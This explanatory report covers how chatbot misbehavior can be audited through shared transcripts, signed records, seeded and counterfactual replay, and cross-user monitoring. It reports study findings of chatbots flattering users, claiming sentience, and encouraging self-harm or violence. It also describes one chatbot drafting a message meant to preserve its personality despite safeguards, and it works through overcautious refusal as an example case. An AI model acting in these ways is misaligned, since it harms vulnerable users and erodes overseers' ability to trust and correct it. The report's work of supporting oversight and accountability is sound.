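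Differences between free-text answers are also harder to measure than differences between lists. A program can use the Jaccard index to measure how much two lists overlap, whether they contain search results or five films named by a chatbot. But two chatbot answers about a Senate race almost never match word for word, and differences in wording may have nothing to do with slant. Someone has to judge what each answer says, and auditors usually use another AI model for this when there are thousands of answers.

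A judge's random mistakes do little harm to the comparison, because they raise the noise floor by about as much as they raise the other differences. But a consistent bias can distort it. Suppose a judge tends to rate friendly answers as flattering. If memory made a chatbot friendlier to Jonas without changing its advice about the deposit, the judge's ratings would wrongly show more sycophancy with memory on. Using judges from two companies helps only if they don't share the bias, so auditors should also compare a sample of the ratings with human ratings.

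Longer conversations are harder to compare because they branch. Maya and Jonas can send the same first message, but if the chatbot supports her and criticizes him, she will probably thank it and he will probably object. A difference between the chatbot's second replies could then come from their accounts, from its first replies or from what they wrote in response. If each reply could go in one of two directions, a conversation with ten replies would have 1,024 possible paths.

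An auditor can send every account the same list of follow-up messages, but some will make no sense after certain replies. The auditor can instead have an AI agent write the messages under fixed instructions, as Morosini and colleagues did for reactions to posts. These messages fit the conversation but differ between runs, so the auditor has to compare averages over many whole conversations. The results will also depend on how well the agent imitates a user. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues similarly concluded that ordinary audits of recommender systems are suitable for single exchanges but of limited use for longer ones unless the audit models how people respond.

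Finally, a chatbot has no exact counterpart to a feed's ranked list. YouTube shows about 20 suggestions beside a video, so Chen and colleagues could compare what people were offered with what they chose. A donated chat usually contains only one answer to each question, not the others the model might have given. X also has a chronological feed, which gave Morosini and colleagues a baseline that the algorithm had not ranked. The closest baseline for a chatbot is an answer with memory off, but the provider's system prompt and training still shape that answer. If they make the chatbot side with every user, comparing answers with memory on and off won't reveal it.

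## What a shared transcript can and cannot prove

Few users can run an audit, so a public report of misbehavior often starts with a copy of one conversation. Suppose Jonas posts a transcript in which the chatbot refuses to write his letter to Maya. Readers need to know whether the exchange is authentic, what caused the refusal, and how common such refusals are. A transcript alone can show at most whether the exchange is authentic.

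### What each record leaves out

Jonas could fake a screenshot with an image editor or by changing the page's text in his browser before capturing it. Even a real screenshot may leave out an earlier message in which he asked the chatbot to refuse.

A share link is harder to fake, because it leads to a copy of the conversation on the provider's own website. An account export is a file containing a user's stored data. Each type of record has gaps:

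| Record | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Whatever was on the screen | Earlier messages and most settings |
| ChatGPT share link | A conversation or a single response, sometimes with images and files | Custom instructions and the list of memories used |
| Claude public link | The conversation and any documents or small apps Claude made in it | Attached files and raw data from connected tools |
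| ChatGPT account export | Saved conversations and other account data | Deleted chats |

Readers of a shared transcript may not see the messages that led to an answer. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a user can share one response without the rest of the conversation, and Google lets Gemini users share a single prompt and response. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says that readers of a shared chat can't see the sender's custom instructions. Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* states that files attached to a Claude chat stay private, so if Jonas had attached the rental contract, readers would see Claude's advice but not the contract.

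Some links don't identify the model. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected public links from five chatbots. The researchers could extract both the model version and the time of each message from ChatGPT and Grok pages, only the version from Gemini pages, and neither from Claude pages.

An export covers many more conversations, but it can take up to seven days to arrive. Users of OpenAI's business and enterprise workspaces can't request one themselves, according to *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The exports that Dash and colleagues studied included saved memories, but a list of memories doesn't show which ones the product used for a particular answer. None of these help pages lists the system prompt among the contents.

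One kind of export provides some evidence about whether a response was due to chance. According to Google's *Export Gemini data*, Gemini writes three drafts for each prompt and by default shows the user only one, but the export tool for administrators includes all three. Suppose Jonas had used Gemini and the drafts were independent. If his request had a 24.5 percent chance of a refusal, both hidden drafts would also be refusals only 6 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent if Gemini always refused the request.

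### One refusal with four possible causes

Suppose Jonas's record is genuine and complete. He asked for a letter rejecting Maya's demand, and the chatbot replied that it could not help with the dispute. At least four causes could have produced exactly those words:

- Training made the model too cautious about quarrels over money, so it refuses nearly everyone.
- The chat interface's system prompt tells the model not to write legal letters.
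- A stored memory mentions that Jonas is being sued over something else, and the model treats the letter as part of that case.
- The model refuses this request once in 200 tries, and Jonas was unlucky.

To tell these causes apart, someone has to send the request many more times under different conditions. In the simplest case, the results would look like this:

| Cause | Jonas's account, memory on | Jonas's account, memory off | API |
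|---|---|---|---|
| Model fault | Usually refuses | Usually refuses | Usually refuses |
| Hidden instruction | Usually refuses | Usually refuses | Rarely refuses |
| Stored memory | Usually refuses | Rarely refuses | Rarely refuses |
| Rare draw | Rarely refuses | Rarely refuses | Rarely refuses |

Memory and chance can both contribute to a refusal, since a memory might raise its probability from 1 to only 30 percent. The API can also differ from the chat interface for reasons other than the system prompt.

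Authentic transcripts can also contradict each other. In the study of 800 ChatGPT and Gemini accounts, Wang and colleagues asked a multiple-choice medical question and got all four possible answers from real accounts. They had chosen a question that produced varied answers, so this result is not typical. But four participants could have posted genuine screenshots, each with a different answer.

One transcript also does not show how common a problem is. If a million people ask for a similar letter and the chatbot refuses one request in 10,000, about 100 people can post a real refusal. Their screenshots would look the same as those from a chatbot that refuses everyone.

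### What a provider's signature could settle

A provider could make transcripts much harder to fake by signing them. Its server would compute a hash of the transcript, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter, then use a secret key to turn the hash into a digital signature. Anyone could check the signature with the provider's public key, but only someone with the secret key could produce a valid one.

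OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages on sharing don't mention signatures. A ChatGPT share link offers some assurance, though less than a signature would, because the copy is on OpenAI's own website. OpenAI advises people to check for the chatgpt.com domain before opening a link. But Jonas can update or delete the shared copy, while a signed file could still be checked for as long as someone kept it.

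An authentic record can still mislead. Jonas could give the chatbot a custom instruction to refuse any request that mentions Maya, then ask it for the letter and share a link to the result. The link would be genuine, but readers would not see the instruction. A signature on the visible text would not reveal it either.

To help establish cause, the signature would also have to cover what the user can't see. The provider could sign the model version, the settings, and hashes of the system prompt and the memories the model used. A hash doesn't reveal the text, so Jonas could publish the signed record without exposing his memories. He could later show them to an investigator, who would recompute the hashes and check that they matched. The provider would need to add random characters before hashing, because otherwise someone could identify a short memory by hashing likely guesses.

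Some processors can also sign a statement of what software they run, which could help outsiders check that the provider used the model it named. Even then, the investigator would know everything that went into the answer but not which part caused the refusal. To find out, the investigator would have to remove the memory or the instruction and run the request again.

A signature on a transcript cannot show how common the refusal is. A hundred signed refusals would prove that the chatbot refused a hundred times, but readers would not know how many other people asked for a letter and got one.

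### Logs from 19 people who reported harm

Long transcripts can reveal patterns that no screenshot could. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs came through a survey and the Human Line Project, which supports such users. They contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82 because some were extremely long.

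The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, or labels for things a user or chatbot might do. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked the messages against the codes. It found delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of users' messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent.

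The researchers reviewed every message that the AI had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. Chatbots discouraged violent thoughts in only 16.7 percent of cases. The paper says they encouraged violent thoughts in 17 percent of cases in one passage, but 33 percent elsewhere.

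A single shared conversation can mislead. In one log, a chatbot wrote a message at the user's request, intended to preserve its personality despite safeguards. The user then pasted versions of it into many other conversations. Someone who saw only one of those later chats would assume the user had written the message, because it would appear as the user's own words.

The percentages should be read with some caution. On a test sample of 560 messages, the AI's labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9 percent of the time. The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages, and in one place more than 80 percent, but its definition is broad. One of the six sycophancy codes covers restating what the user said to show understanding, which ordinary helpful replies also do. The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show that chatbots behaved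 differently with users who came to harm.

The cause of the behavior is also uncertain. Moore and colleagues attribute 81 percent of the chats to GPT-4o, but they could not determine which model nine of the 19 participants had used. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have invited affection and stayed longer.

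The sample can't show how common such experiences are, because the participants came forward after being harmed and the researchers excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. The logs do show that the participants had these conversations with real products. Journalists had also investigated and confirmed the events described in some participants' logs.

### Who is missing from public collections

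Larger collections of transcripts don't select users for having been harmed, but they leave out other users. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to a chatbot in return for permission to publish the conversations. They collected more than a million from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

Zhao and colleagues hosted the chatbot on Hugging Face, a site popular with programmers, so they expected many of its users to work in technology. The chatbot required no account, and they suspected that anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid elsewhere. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that free access may have attracted people with lower incomes or from countries where ChatGPT is banned.

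WildChat has a more basic limitation for studying personalization. Its chatbot used OpenAI's models through the API, without users' ChatGPT accounts, so stored memories and custom instructions could not affect the answers. Sycophancy tailored to a user could appear in WildChat only if it drew on something the user revealed in the same conversation.

Comparing one person's conversations over time is also difficult. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, which can merge two people in one household into a single user or split one person who changes networks into two. For this reason, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which used this release to study how people's habits changed, treats its results for individual users with caution. It also found huge, irregular spikes in the number of daily conversations later in the data.

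The ShareChat collection contains 142,808 conversations that people chose to share from real products. Memory could have shaped the answers, but people who open a shared link can't see that memory. Yan and colleagues found the links through the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages. Of the conversations, 72 percent came from ChatGPT and less than 1 percent from Claude. Conversations from many workplaces are missing because links from ChatGPT's business workspaces open only for members of that workspace.

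The choice of collection can affect how common a behavior seems. Yan and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation software to flag 2.9 percent of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05 percent in the original WildChat study. People may avoid sharing their worst conversations, but that might not explain the whole gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which compares ShareChat with WildChat-4.8M, notes that the collections also differ in geography and model versions.

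People who receive tailored flattery may be missing from both kinds of collection. Even if they come to suspect an answer that pleased them, the conversation may be too personal to publish.

### When shared chats appeared in Google

Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used an AI model to check 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users and found personal information in 34.5 percent of them. Only 1.5 percent of those messages stated the user's age, while 25.1 percent mentioned work or education and 11.6 percent mentioned the user's mental state. Together, such details can identify someone, and a chatbot would also use them to tailor its advice.

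In summer 2025, many people learned that ChatGPT conversations they had shared were easy to find, because ChatGPT had an option to make shared chats discoverable by search engines. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the magazine Fast Company had found nearly 4,500 such conversations in Google's results. OpenAI removed the option on July 31. Its security chief said the feature made it too easy to share things accidentally, in a statement reproduced in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025). *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) puts the number of exposed ChatGPT conversations at almost 100,000.

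The problem returned in July 2026, when Reddit users found that a search phrase brought up a long list of shared Claude conversations. Anthropic said it did not give search engines a directory of shared chats. Search engines could still find a link if someone posted it publicly.

Blocking search engines can also backfire. A website can add a "noindex" instruction to a page to tell Google not to list it, and can separately tell Google not to open the page. Search Engine Journal explains that if Google doesn't open the page, it can't read the noindex instruction, so it can still list the page's address if it finds a link elsewhere. On July 27, Claude's shared pages had both instructions, though it was unclear whether the noindex instruction had been there before the exposure.

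The default way to share a Claude chat is now with specific people by email, according to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*. Users on individual plans can still create public links. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* warns that turning off a link can't remove copies other people have made. These precautions protect users but make it harder for strangers to compare conversations and for researchers to build collections like ShareChat.

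Tailored misbehavior makes this conflict worse because the private information is part of the evidence. To show that a memory about his mother's illness had changed the answer he got, Jonas would have to reveal the memory. He could instead give the full record to someone he trusts and publish only the results of his tests. The Human Line Project similarly had identifying details removed from its members' logs before Moore and colleagues read them.

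### A minimum useful report

A useful report gives other people enough information to repeat the test and judge the result. For Jonas's refusal, it could be as short as this:

| Item | Jonas's entry |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | A link to the whole chat, from the first message |
| Time | December 3, 2026, 6:40 p.m., Berlin time |
| Model label | The name in the app's menu, with his plan and device |
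| Memory state | Memory on, no custom instructions, one note about a lawsuit |
| Number of retries | 10 new chats with memory on, with 6 refusals |
| Result with memory off | 10 new chats, with no refusals |

If memory made no difference, a gap as large as 6 refusals to none would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time. A gap of 3 to none would arise about 21 percent of the time, which is too often to conclude that memory caused it. Jonas should leave the original refusal out of the count, because he started testing only after he got it. He should also report every retry, because anyone who tries often enough will probably get a refusal, even if refusals are rare.

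On ChatGPT, he can run both halves of the test in temporary chats, which don't create memories that could affect the next attempt. According to OpenAI, the "Unpersonalized" option leaves out plugins and custom instructions as well as memories. Someone who uses custom instructions or plugins should therefore remove them before both halves, because either could cause a difference in the results.

Even in the unpersonalized setting, OpenAI may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. A test with memory off may therefore be least reliable for conversations about suicide or violence, where the evidence matters most.

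Jonas would also need somewhere to send his report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. The systems required between 4 and about 20 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Developers told the researchers they needed to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user had used a website, the API or another product. Of these details, most forms asked only for the model's name.

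The researchers built FLARE-AI to connect these existing systems through one standard report. The report has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and people see only the questions relevant to their case. A reporter can download the report without FLARE-AI keeping a copy, then choose which companies, agencies or databases should receive it. This would help when a fault affects several chatbots, because developers rarely share reports with competitors.

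According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), the system was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organizations. The list of details that developers asked for also doesn't include memory or the number of retries. From the listed details alone, a developer could identify the product Jonas used but could not tell whether his refusal came from a stored memory or a rare draw.

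## Replaying a conversation with the same random numbers

If Jonas's provider had saved enough information about his request, it could find out whether a stored memory caused the refusal. It could first use seeded replay, which means re-running the request with the same model, inputs and seed (the number that fixes the random draws) to regenerate the same answer. It could then remove the memory, keep everything else the same, and see whether the chatbot still refuses.

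### What the provider has to record

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, write an answer as the output of a function:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the input, s is the seed, and M is the model's code and weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. D is the deployment, meaning the serving software, the chips and how the chips share the work. T is a set of calculation settings that stay fixed while the server runs, and B describes the batch. In a batch-invariant system, changing B never changes y, so the provider can leave B out of the record. Otherwise the provider would have to record what else the server was processing at every token.

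*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) guarantees repeatable answers under similar conditions, but not if the provider changes the type of chip, the software version, the number format or the number of chips that share the model.

A full record of Jonas's refusal would contain:

| Item | What the provider saves |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version of the weights, not the name in the menu |
| Text | The system prompt, the memories the product selected, earlier messages, attached files and his request |
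| Tool results | Everything that a search or program returned, in order |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p threshold and length limit |
| Seed | The number that started the random sequence |
| Software and hardware | Version of the serving software, type and number of chips, fixed calculation settings |
| Router and filters | The model the router chose and anything a filter blocked |

The provider has to copy the memories when the model answers, since the product may rewrite them later. To replay the request, the provider loads the recorded version of the model, gives it the recorded text and seed, and compares the new answer with the old one token by token. When the model calls the web search tool, the provider returns the saved result instead of searching again.

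A match over a long answer is strong evidence that the transcript is genuine and the record complete. Suppose the refusal has 200 tokens and the model gave each one a 90 percent chance. An unrelated seed would then have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reproducing the whole text. A match on a five-word refusal is much weaker evidence, because many seeds could produce the same words.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because someone may have altered the transcript, the record may be incomplete, or the server may have rounded differently. Qin and colleagues tested the repeatable-answer modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. They varied conditions such as the batch and the way the server split up the prompt, and compared the model's scores down to the last bit. With Llama3.1-8B, three of the four set-ups matched every time. With Gemma3-4B, all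 four produced mismatches under every kind of variation, and one matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed.

Many of these differences would be too small to change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. Before a provider accuses a user of faking a transcript, it should measure the noise floor for replay by replaying records it knows are genuine and counting how often they fail to match.

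### Choosing tokens with seeded noise

The Gumbel-max method gives each token the same chance of being picked as a single random draw would, but uses a separate random number for each candidate. It picks the token with the largest value of

log p<sub>i</sub> + g<sub>i</sub>, where g<sub>i</sub> = −log(−log u<sub>i</sub>)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the token's probability and u<sub>i</sub> is a random number between 0 and 1. The software computes u<sub>i</sub> from the seed, the position in the answer and the token itself, so it can recompute the same number later. For the first word of the reply to Jonas, one seed might give:

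| First token | Probability | Log-probability | u | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here" | 66.5% | −0.41 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.46 |
| "Sorry" | 24.5% | −1.41 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.09 |
| "Before" | 9.0% | −2.41 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −2.04 |

"Sorry" has the largest total, so Jonas gets a refusal even though "Here" was more probable. Over many seeds, "Sorry" is chosen 24.5 percent of the time. This is because the token with the largest total also has the smallest value of (−log u<sub>i</sub>)/p<sub>i</sub>. That value behaves like the time until an alarm goes off, with an average wait of 1/p<sub>i</sub>, so doubling a token's probability halves its average wait. The chance that a token's alarm goes off first is exactly p<sub>i</sub>.

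*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler of this kind in SGLang. The random numbers must be tied to the request rather than to its place in the batch, because a server moves requests around as others finish. Even then, other users' requests can change the answers. Xin and colleagues ran seeded requests in SGLang's deterministic mode, which is meant to make answers repeatable, and added one request with different sampling settings to the same batch. The seeded answers changed in all 20 such tests.

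### Removing the memory and keeping the seed

An exact replay confirms what happened but doesn't explain why. To find out why, the provider can run a counterfactual replay, which keeps the seed but removes or swaps the memory, and compare the two answers.

Suppose the chatbot has written "B should" in its verdict for Maya, and the next token will be either "pay" or "not". Her memories include complaints about unreliable friends. The chance of "pay" is 75 percent with the memories and 50 percent without them. With the memories, the log-probabilities are −0.29 for "pay" and −1.39 for "not". Without them, both are −0.69.

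If the seed gives "pay" a noise of 0.2 and "not" a noise of 0.9, the totals with the memories are −0.09 and −0.49, so Maya reads that Jonas should pay. Without the memories, the totals are −0.49 and 0.21, so she reads that he should not. The random numbers were the same both times, so the memories caused the change in the answer.

Other seeds give other results. Over many pairs of answers, the outcomes would be:

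| With memories | Without memories | Same seed | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pay" | "pay" | 50% | 37.5% |
| "pay" | "not" | 25% | 37.5% |
| "not" | "pay" | 0% | 12.5% |
| "not" | "not" | 25% | 12.5% |

With different seeds, half the pairs disagree, and a quarter of those disagreements wrongly suggest that the memories hurt Maya's case. Using the same seed reduces the disagreements to a quarter of the pairs, and in all of those the memories help her.

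The gain in precision follows from a standard formula. Let X be 1 if the answer with memories is "pay" and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the answer without them. Then

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much the two answers vary together. It is zero when the seeds are different, so the variance of the difference is 0.1875 + 0.25 = 0.4375. With a shared seed, both answers are "pay" half the time, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the variance falls to 0.4375 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.1875. To estimate the 25-point effect with a standard error of 5 points, the provider would need 175 pairs with different seeds but only 75 with shared seeds.

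Sharing seeds helps more when the effect is small. If the memories raised the chance of "pay" from 50 to 52 percent, shared seeds would cut the variance from 0.4996 to 0.0196, so the provider would need about 1/25 as many pairs.

These figures are for a single token, and the benefit fades in longer answers. The reply to Maya might open with a remark about how often friends have let her down if the model has her memories, and with a remark that both sides have a point if it doesn't. By the 40th token, the shared noise is applied to two unrelated sentences, so it no longer pushes both answers the same way. The covariance falls toward zero and the variance climbs back toward 0.4375.

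Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then in batches. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately. Those runs differed only in rounding, and removing a memory would usually make the answers diverge sooner.

The provider can delay the point where the replay diverges from the original by keeping the original text up to "B should" and regenerating only the rest. But this measures only the memories' effect on the last step. If the memories had already biased the reasoning before the verdict, that bias would remain in the text the provider kept.

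The provider can replace the memory with an unrelated person's memory of similar length instead of removing it. This isolates the effect of the memory's contents, as in the experiments with mismatched user profiles.

### One replay explains one answer

If the provider replays Maya's "pay" verdict once without her memories and gets "pay" again, the memories may still be harmful, because in the example two-thirds of her "pay" verdicts would stay the same without them. If the verdict changes, the provider has explained that answer but still doesn't know whether the memories change one verdict in four or one in 4,000. To estimate that rate, it has to repeat the comparison with many new seeds. It also needs to test many accounts to find out how common the fault is.

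The explanation of a single answer also depends on the sampler. When there are more than two candidate tokens, two samplers with identical probabilities can map the same random numbers to different tokens. Replaying Maya's conversation without her memories might therefore change the verdict under one sampler but not the other. The 25-point difference in rates doesn't depend on which sampler is used.

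Finding the responsible memory takes more replays. If the product added 16 notes to the context, the provider can replay the conversation 16 times, leaving out a different note each time. But if two notes record the same complaint, removing only one may change nothing, because the other has the same effect. The provider would have to remove both to find the cause.

### What exact replay costs

Ordinary servers rarely repeat a long answer exactly, even without random sampling. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 math problems at three levels of traffic, using SGLang's standard settings and greedy decoding. The text of the answer changed on 790 problems, and the final result changed on 33. An approximate replay would therefore have been enough for many purposes, but not for checking a transcript word for word.

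The first deterministic modes removed this variation by using one conservative method for each calculation, whatever the batch size. Gond and colleagues measured the slowdown in SGLang on an Nvidia H100 PCIe chip and found that throughput (the text a server processes per second) fell by 24 to 36 percent with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, the server produced 931 tokens a second in standard mode but 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer, because all 11 had to use the slower calculations.

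Three systems from 2026 reduce the cost in different ways:

| System | Models and hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 (January) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an H100 PCIe | 911 tokens a second in the test with 11 requests |
| CoRun (August) | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| Detent (November) | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s | 1.04–1.17 times the standard latency per output token |

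LLM-42 first generates tokens the fast way. It then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size, so the rounding is always the same. If a token differs, LLM-42 corrects it and discards everything after it. In one test, more than half the requests needed no correction.

CoRun processes each new prompt by itself, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. This works well on a busy server, but a quiet server mostly processes dummy entries. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once it padded the batch beyond 64 entries.

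Many fast calculation methods are batch-invariant on their own, so Detent keeps these methods but fixes in advance which one the server uses. On the same models, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard latency. Xin and colleagues also replayed 512 seeded answers at temperature 1 on each of three models, with different batches, and every replay matched the original bit for bit. These seeded runs had 84 to 92 percent of the standard throughput.

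The low overhead depends on tuning Detent for the traffic it will get. In the worst case, long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for long documents. All of these results come from Detent's developers, who tested open models on a few chips. The overhead may be different for providers of the largest chatbots.

LLM-42 can apply its checks only to requests that must be repeatable, which saves money when there are few of them. This is less useful for investigating complaints, because the provider can't know in advance which answers users will complain about and so would need every answer to be repeatable. When every request had to be repeatable in Xin and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, their own adaptation of LLM-42 had a median response time about four to five times Detent's. The relevant overhead for complaints is therefore closer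 to Detent's extra 4 to 17 percent on every answer.

A provider that only wants to estimate a rate can avoid this overhead by running the request many times on an ordinary server, with and without the memory, so that the small rounding differences average out.

### Checking an answer without an exact match

A provider can also check a recorded answer without generating a new one. It feeds the recorded text back into the model and, at each position, computes which token the model should have picked given the recorded seed. That token should match the recorded one almost every time, and any mismatch should be a near-tie between the two tokens. A mismatch at one position doesn't affect later positions, because the check always continues from the recorded text.

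If rounding changed 0.19 percent of choices, as batching did in one experiment on a small model, a genuine answer of 1,000 tokens would have about two mismatches. If the check found 50, the provider would have good reason to think the answer came from a different model, settings or input. Xin and colleagues list two published methods, TOPLOC and DiFR, that verify outputs despite this kind of variation.

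Checking a recorded answer also takes less computing time than generating one, because the model can process the whole text at once. Gond and colleagues put the difference at one to two orders of magnitude. If the provider repeats the check with the memory removed, the first recorded token that the model would not have picked with the same random numbers shows where the answer would have diverged. The provider still has to generate the rest of the new answer to see what the chatbot would have written after that point.

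### What outsiders can use today

Outsiders once had a limited version of seeded replay. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced two API fields for two of its models. One let developers choose a seed, and the other gave each response a fingerprint, a short code for the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings that produced it. If the seed, the fingerprint and all other settings matched, OpenAI expected answers to be mostly identical.

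OpenAI's own demonstration fell short of that. It requested a short news item about a journey to Mars five times, with the same seed and a temperature of zero. The five responses had the same fingerprint but included four different texts. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* shows a similar test of the feature at a temperature of 0.7. Two of the three stories were identical, and the third diverged after two sentences. Microsoft warns that such differences are "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer answers vary more.

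OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks both fields as deprecated. OpenAI recommends a newer interface for new projects, but its settings, listed in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, do not include a seed. Developers have lost other controls too. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not support custom temperature or top-p values or return token probabilities.

Google's controls vary by product and model. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a seed that makes the model try to repeat its answer but doesn't guarantee that it will. Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese guide for app developers, lists temperature and top-p among the settings that the latest general-use Gemini models no longer support. Its table of available settings doesn't include a seed.

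The clearest accounts of Claude's sampling controls come from other companies. According to LiteLLM, a tool that connects developers to many models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request changes the default temperature or top-p. OpenRouter, a similar service, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores both settings. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* adds that developers can't switch off thinking in these two models, which is another source of random variation.

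Outsiders can therefore replay a conversation exactly only on open models that they run themselves. Even a perfect API seed would not have reproduced Jonas's refusal, because the API request would lack the memories and system prompt of the chat interface. For ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, outsiders have to repeat the question many times or persuade the provider to run the replay.

### Private records, new searches and old models

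A replay record can contain a user's memories, private chats and emails. Providers already store much of this so that users can reopen old conversations, but a replay record adds a new risk because it keeps a memory after the user has deleted it. Providers could encrypt the records, delete them along with the chat, and let staff open one only after the user reports a problem. Users could then no longer have a deleted chat investigated, which seems a fair tradeoff for control over their data.

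Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. OpenAI's newer API stores responses for at least 30 days by default, with some exceptions, and Anthropic generally requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.1. Storing the extra details for the same period would be enough when a user complains within a week, but not for faults like the one in Codex that a user traced more than three months after the release that caused it. A provider could ask some users for permission to keep their records longer, though people who agree may have less sensitive conversations than those who refuse.

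Tools are easy to handle in an exact replay because the provider can return their saved results. In a counterfactual replay, the model may make a tool request that wasn't in the original. Suppose an agent searches for "cancellation rights holiday flat" with Jonas's memories and "how to settle a dispute with a friend" without them. The provider has no saved result for the second search, so it can either stop the replay there or run the search now and accept that the web has changed. It must not let the agent repeat real actions, such as sending Maya an email. For agents, counterfactual replay is most reliable up to the first new tool request.

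Providers also replace models and shut them down. OpenAI replaced the model behind "chat-latest", the API name for the newest model in ChatGPT, on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. It has announced that GPT-5.1 will shut down on April 1, 2027, less than 17 months after the date in that version's name. A provider can keep the weights after it closes public access. Keeping the old chips and software is harder, and Xin and colleagues warn that Detent's answers match only within one deployment. On newer chips, the provider could still use the token-by-token check, which tolerates some differences in rounding.

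Users would also have to trust the result, because only the provider has the model's weights. It could decline to replay the cases most likely to embarrass it, or publish only the replays where memory made no difference. An independent auditor could reduce that risk by choosing the complaints and watching the replays on the provider's own servers.

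## Monitoring across users by providers and outside researchers

Replaying Jonas's refusal could show what caused it, but finding out how many other people get the same treatment requires looking across accounts. Jonas sees only his own chats, and a research team sees only the accounts it recruits. The provider sees far more because every conversation passes through its servers, and the provider can record which memories, model and settings were used for each answer.

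Even the provider's view has gaps. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), for example, used chats only from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may have more sensitive conversations.

### How averages can reward harm

Providers can judge a new model partly by its approval rating, the share of rated answers that get a thumbs-up. Suppose the rating is 80 percent, and an update makes the chatbot flatter only the 2 percent of users who most enjoy flattery. If their approval rises to 95 percent and everyone else's stays the same, the overall rating rises to 80.3 percent, so the update looks like a small improvement. Ratings also misled OpenAI when it tested its GPT-4o update in April 2025, although that update's fault affected nearly all users.

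Users' approval ratings may detect some harms only after the user has noticed them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion or scripted every message to a romantic partner. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret.

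These data can't show that the harmful behavior caused the higher ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated franker answers. But the results are a good reason for providers to measure misbehavior directly and report results for the worst-affected groups alongside the average.

### A monitor in four steps

The provider starts by choosing a behavior, such as taking the user's side in a quarrel, and has an AI model check a sample of conversations for it. When the behavior is rare, the checker's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in 0.1 percent of conversations. The checker catches 90 percent of these cases but also flags 1 percent of harmless conversations. It will flag 1.089 percent of all conversations, and only about one flag in 12 will be correct. If the provider has estimated both error rates by comparing the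 checker with human raters, it can correct the result:

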